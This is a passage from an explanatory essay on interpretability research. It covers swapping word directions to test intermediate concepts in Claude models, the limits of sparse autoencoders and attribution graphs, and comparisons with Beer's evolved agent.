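Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer for the same or a later token. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, because a direction might promote a word in one prompt only through some peculiarity of that prompt. Multiplying the activity at layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores shows which words that activity tends to make the model output.

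When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contained the direction for "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping this direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

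The researchers chose directions that affect words, so changing them could be expected to change the answer. To address this concern, they built another representation of each intermediate concept without the Jacobian, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this average into a part that the word directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the word directions fixed.

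This is further evidence that a signal's strength is a poor guide to its importance, as Lampinen and colleagues found in much smaller networks. It also suggests a problem for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct as much of the activity as possible. They could have a low error and still miss the small part of the activity that a task depends on.

Word directions can also show whether a model uses the information it carries. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activity in both tasks, so a probe would not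 have shown that only the author question depended on that direction.

The word directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's overall activity, and the model can produce fluent text and make many simple inferences without them. The method's results are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that have a single token. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

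We can't add these figures to those from attribution graphs to calculate how much of a large model researchers understand. A swap may succeed even if nobody knows how the model found the intermediate concept or turned it into an answer. A signal that accounts for 90% of the variance may have little to do with the question being asked. Researchers haven't measured how much of a model's whole behaviour either method explains.

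The evidence also comes mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and their questions partly prompted some of the later findings.

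### Which habits carry over?

Researchers can still predict the result of an intervention before they make it, as Beer did when he cut one connection in the circle-catcher. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model thinks through a problem using things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in similar situations without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the directions for words such as "honest" largely reversed the improvement, which suggests that the training worked through those directions rather than in some other way.

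Predictions from attribution graphs are less exact than those for Beer's agent, where he could calculate every prediction from the equations as accurately as he needed. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features, the size of the effect on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement model were similar to those in the original model, but the differences grew over further layers. The predicted size of an effect could become badly wrong even where its direction was still roughly right.

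Exhaustive analysis does not work for large language models. Beer could follow his agent through every trial used to evolve it and trace its usual behaviour to a few interneurons. An attribution graph of a language model covers one prompt, and researchers usually remove about 90% of its nodes before trying to read it. They can extend the analysis to a narrow family of prompts, such as all sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list all the prompts a language model might receive.

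Researchers therefore have to rely on samples. If the 50 questions about intermediate concepts were a random sample of such questions, a success rate of 70% would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. Rare exceptions are a bigger problem, because if a mechanism differed on one question in a thousand, there would be about a 95% chance that none of the 50 questions showed the difference. Unseen passing, which usually defeated the best agent in the two-circle task, was about this rare.
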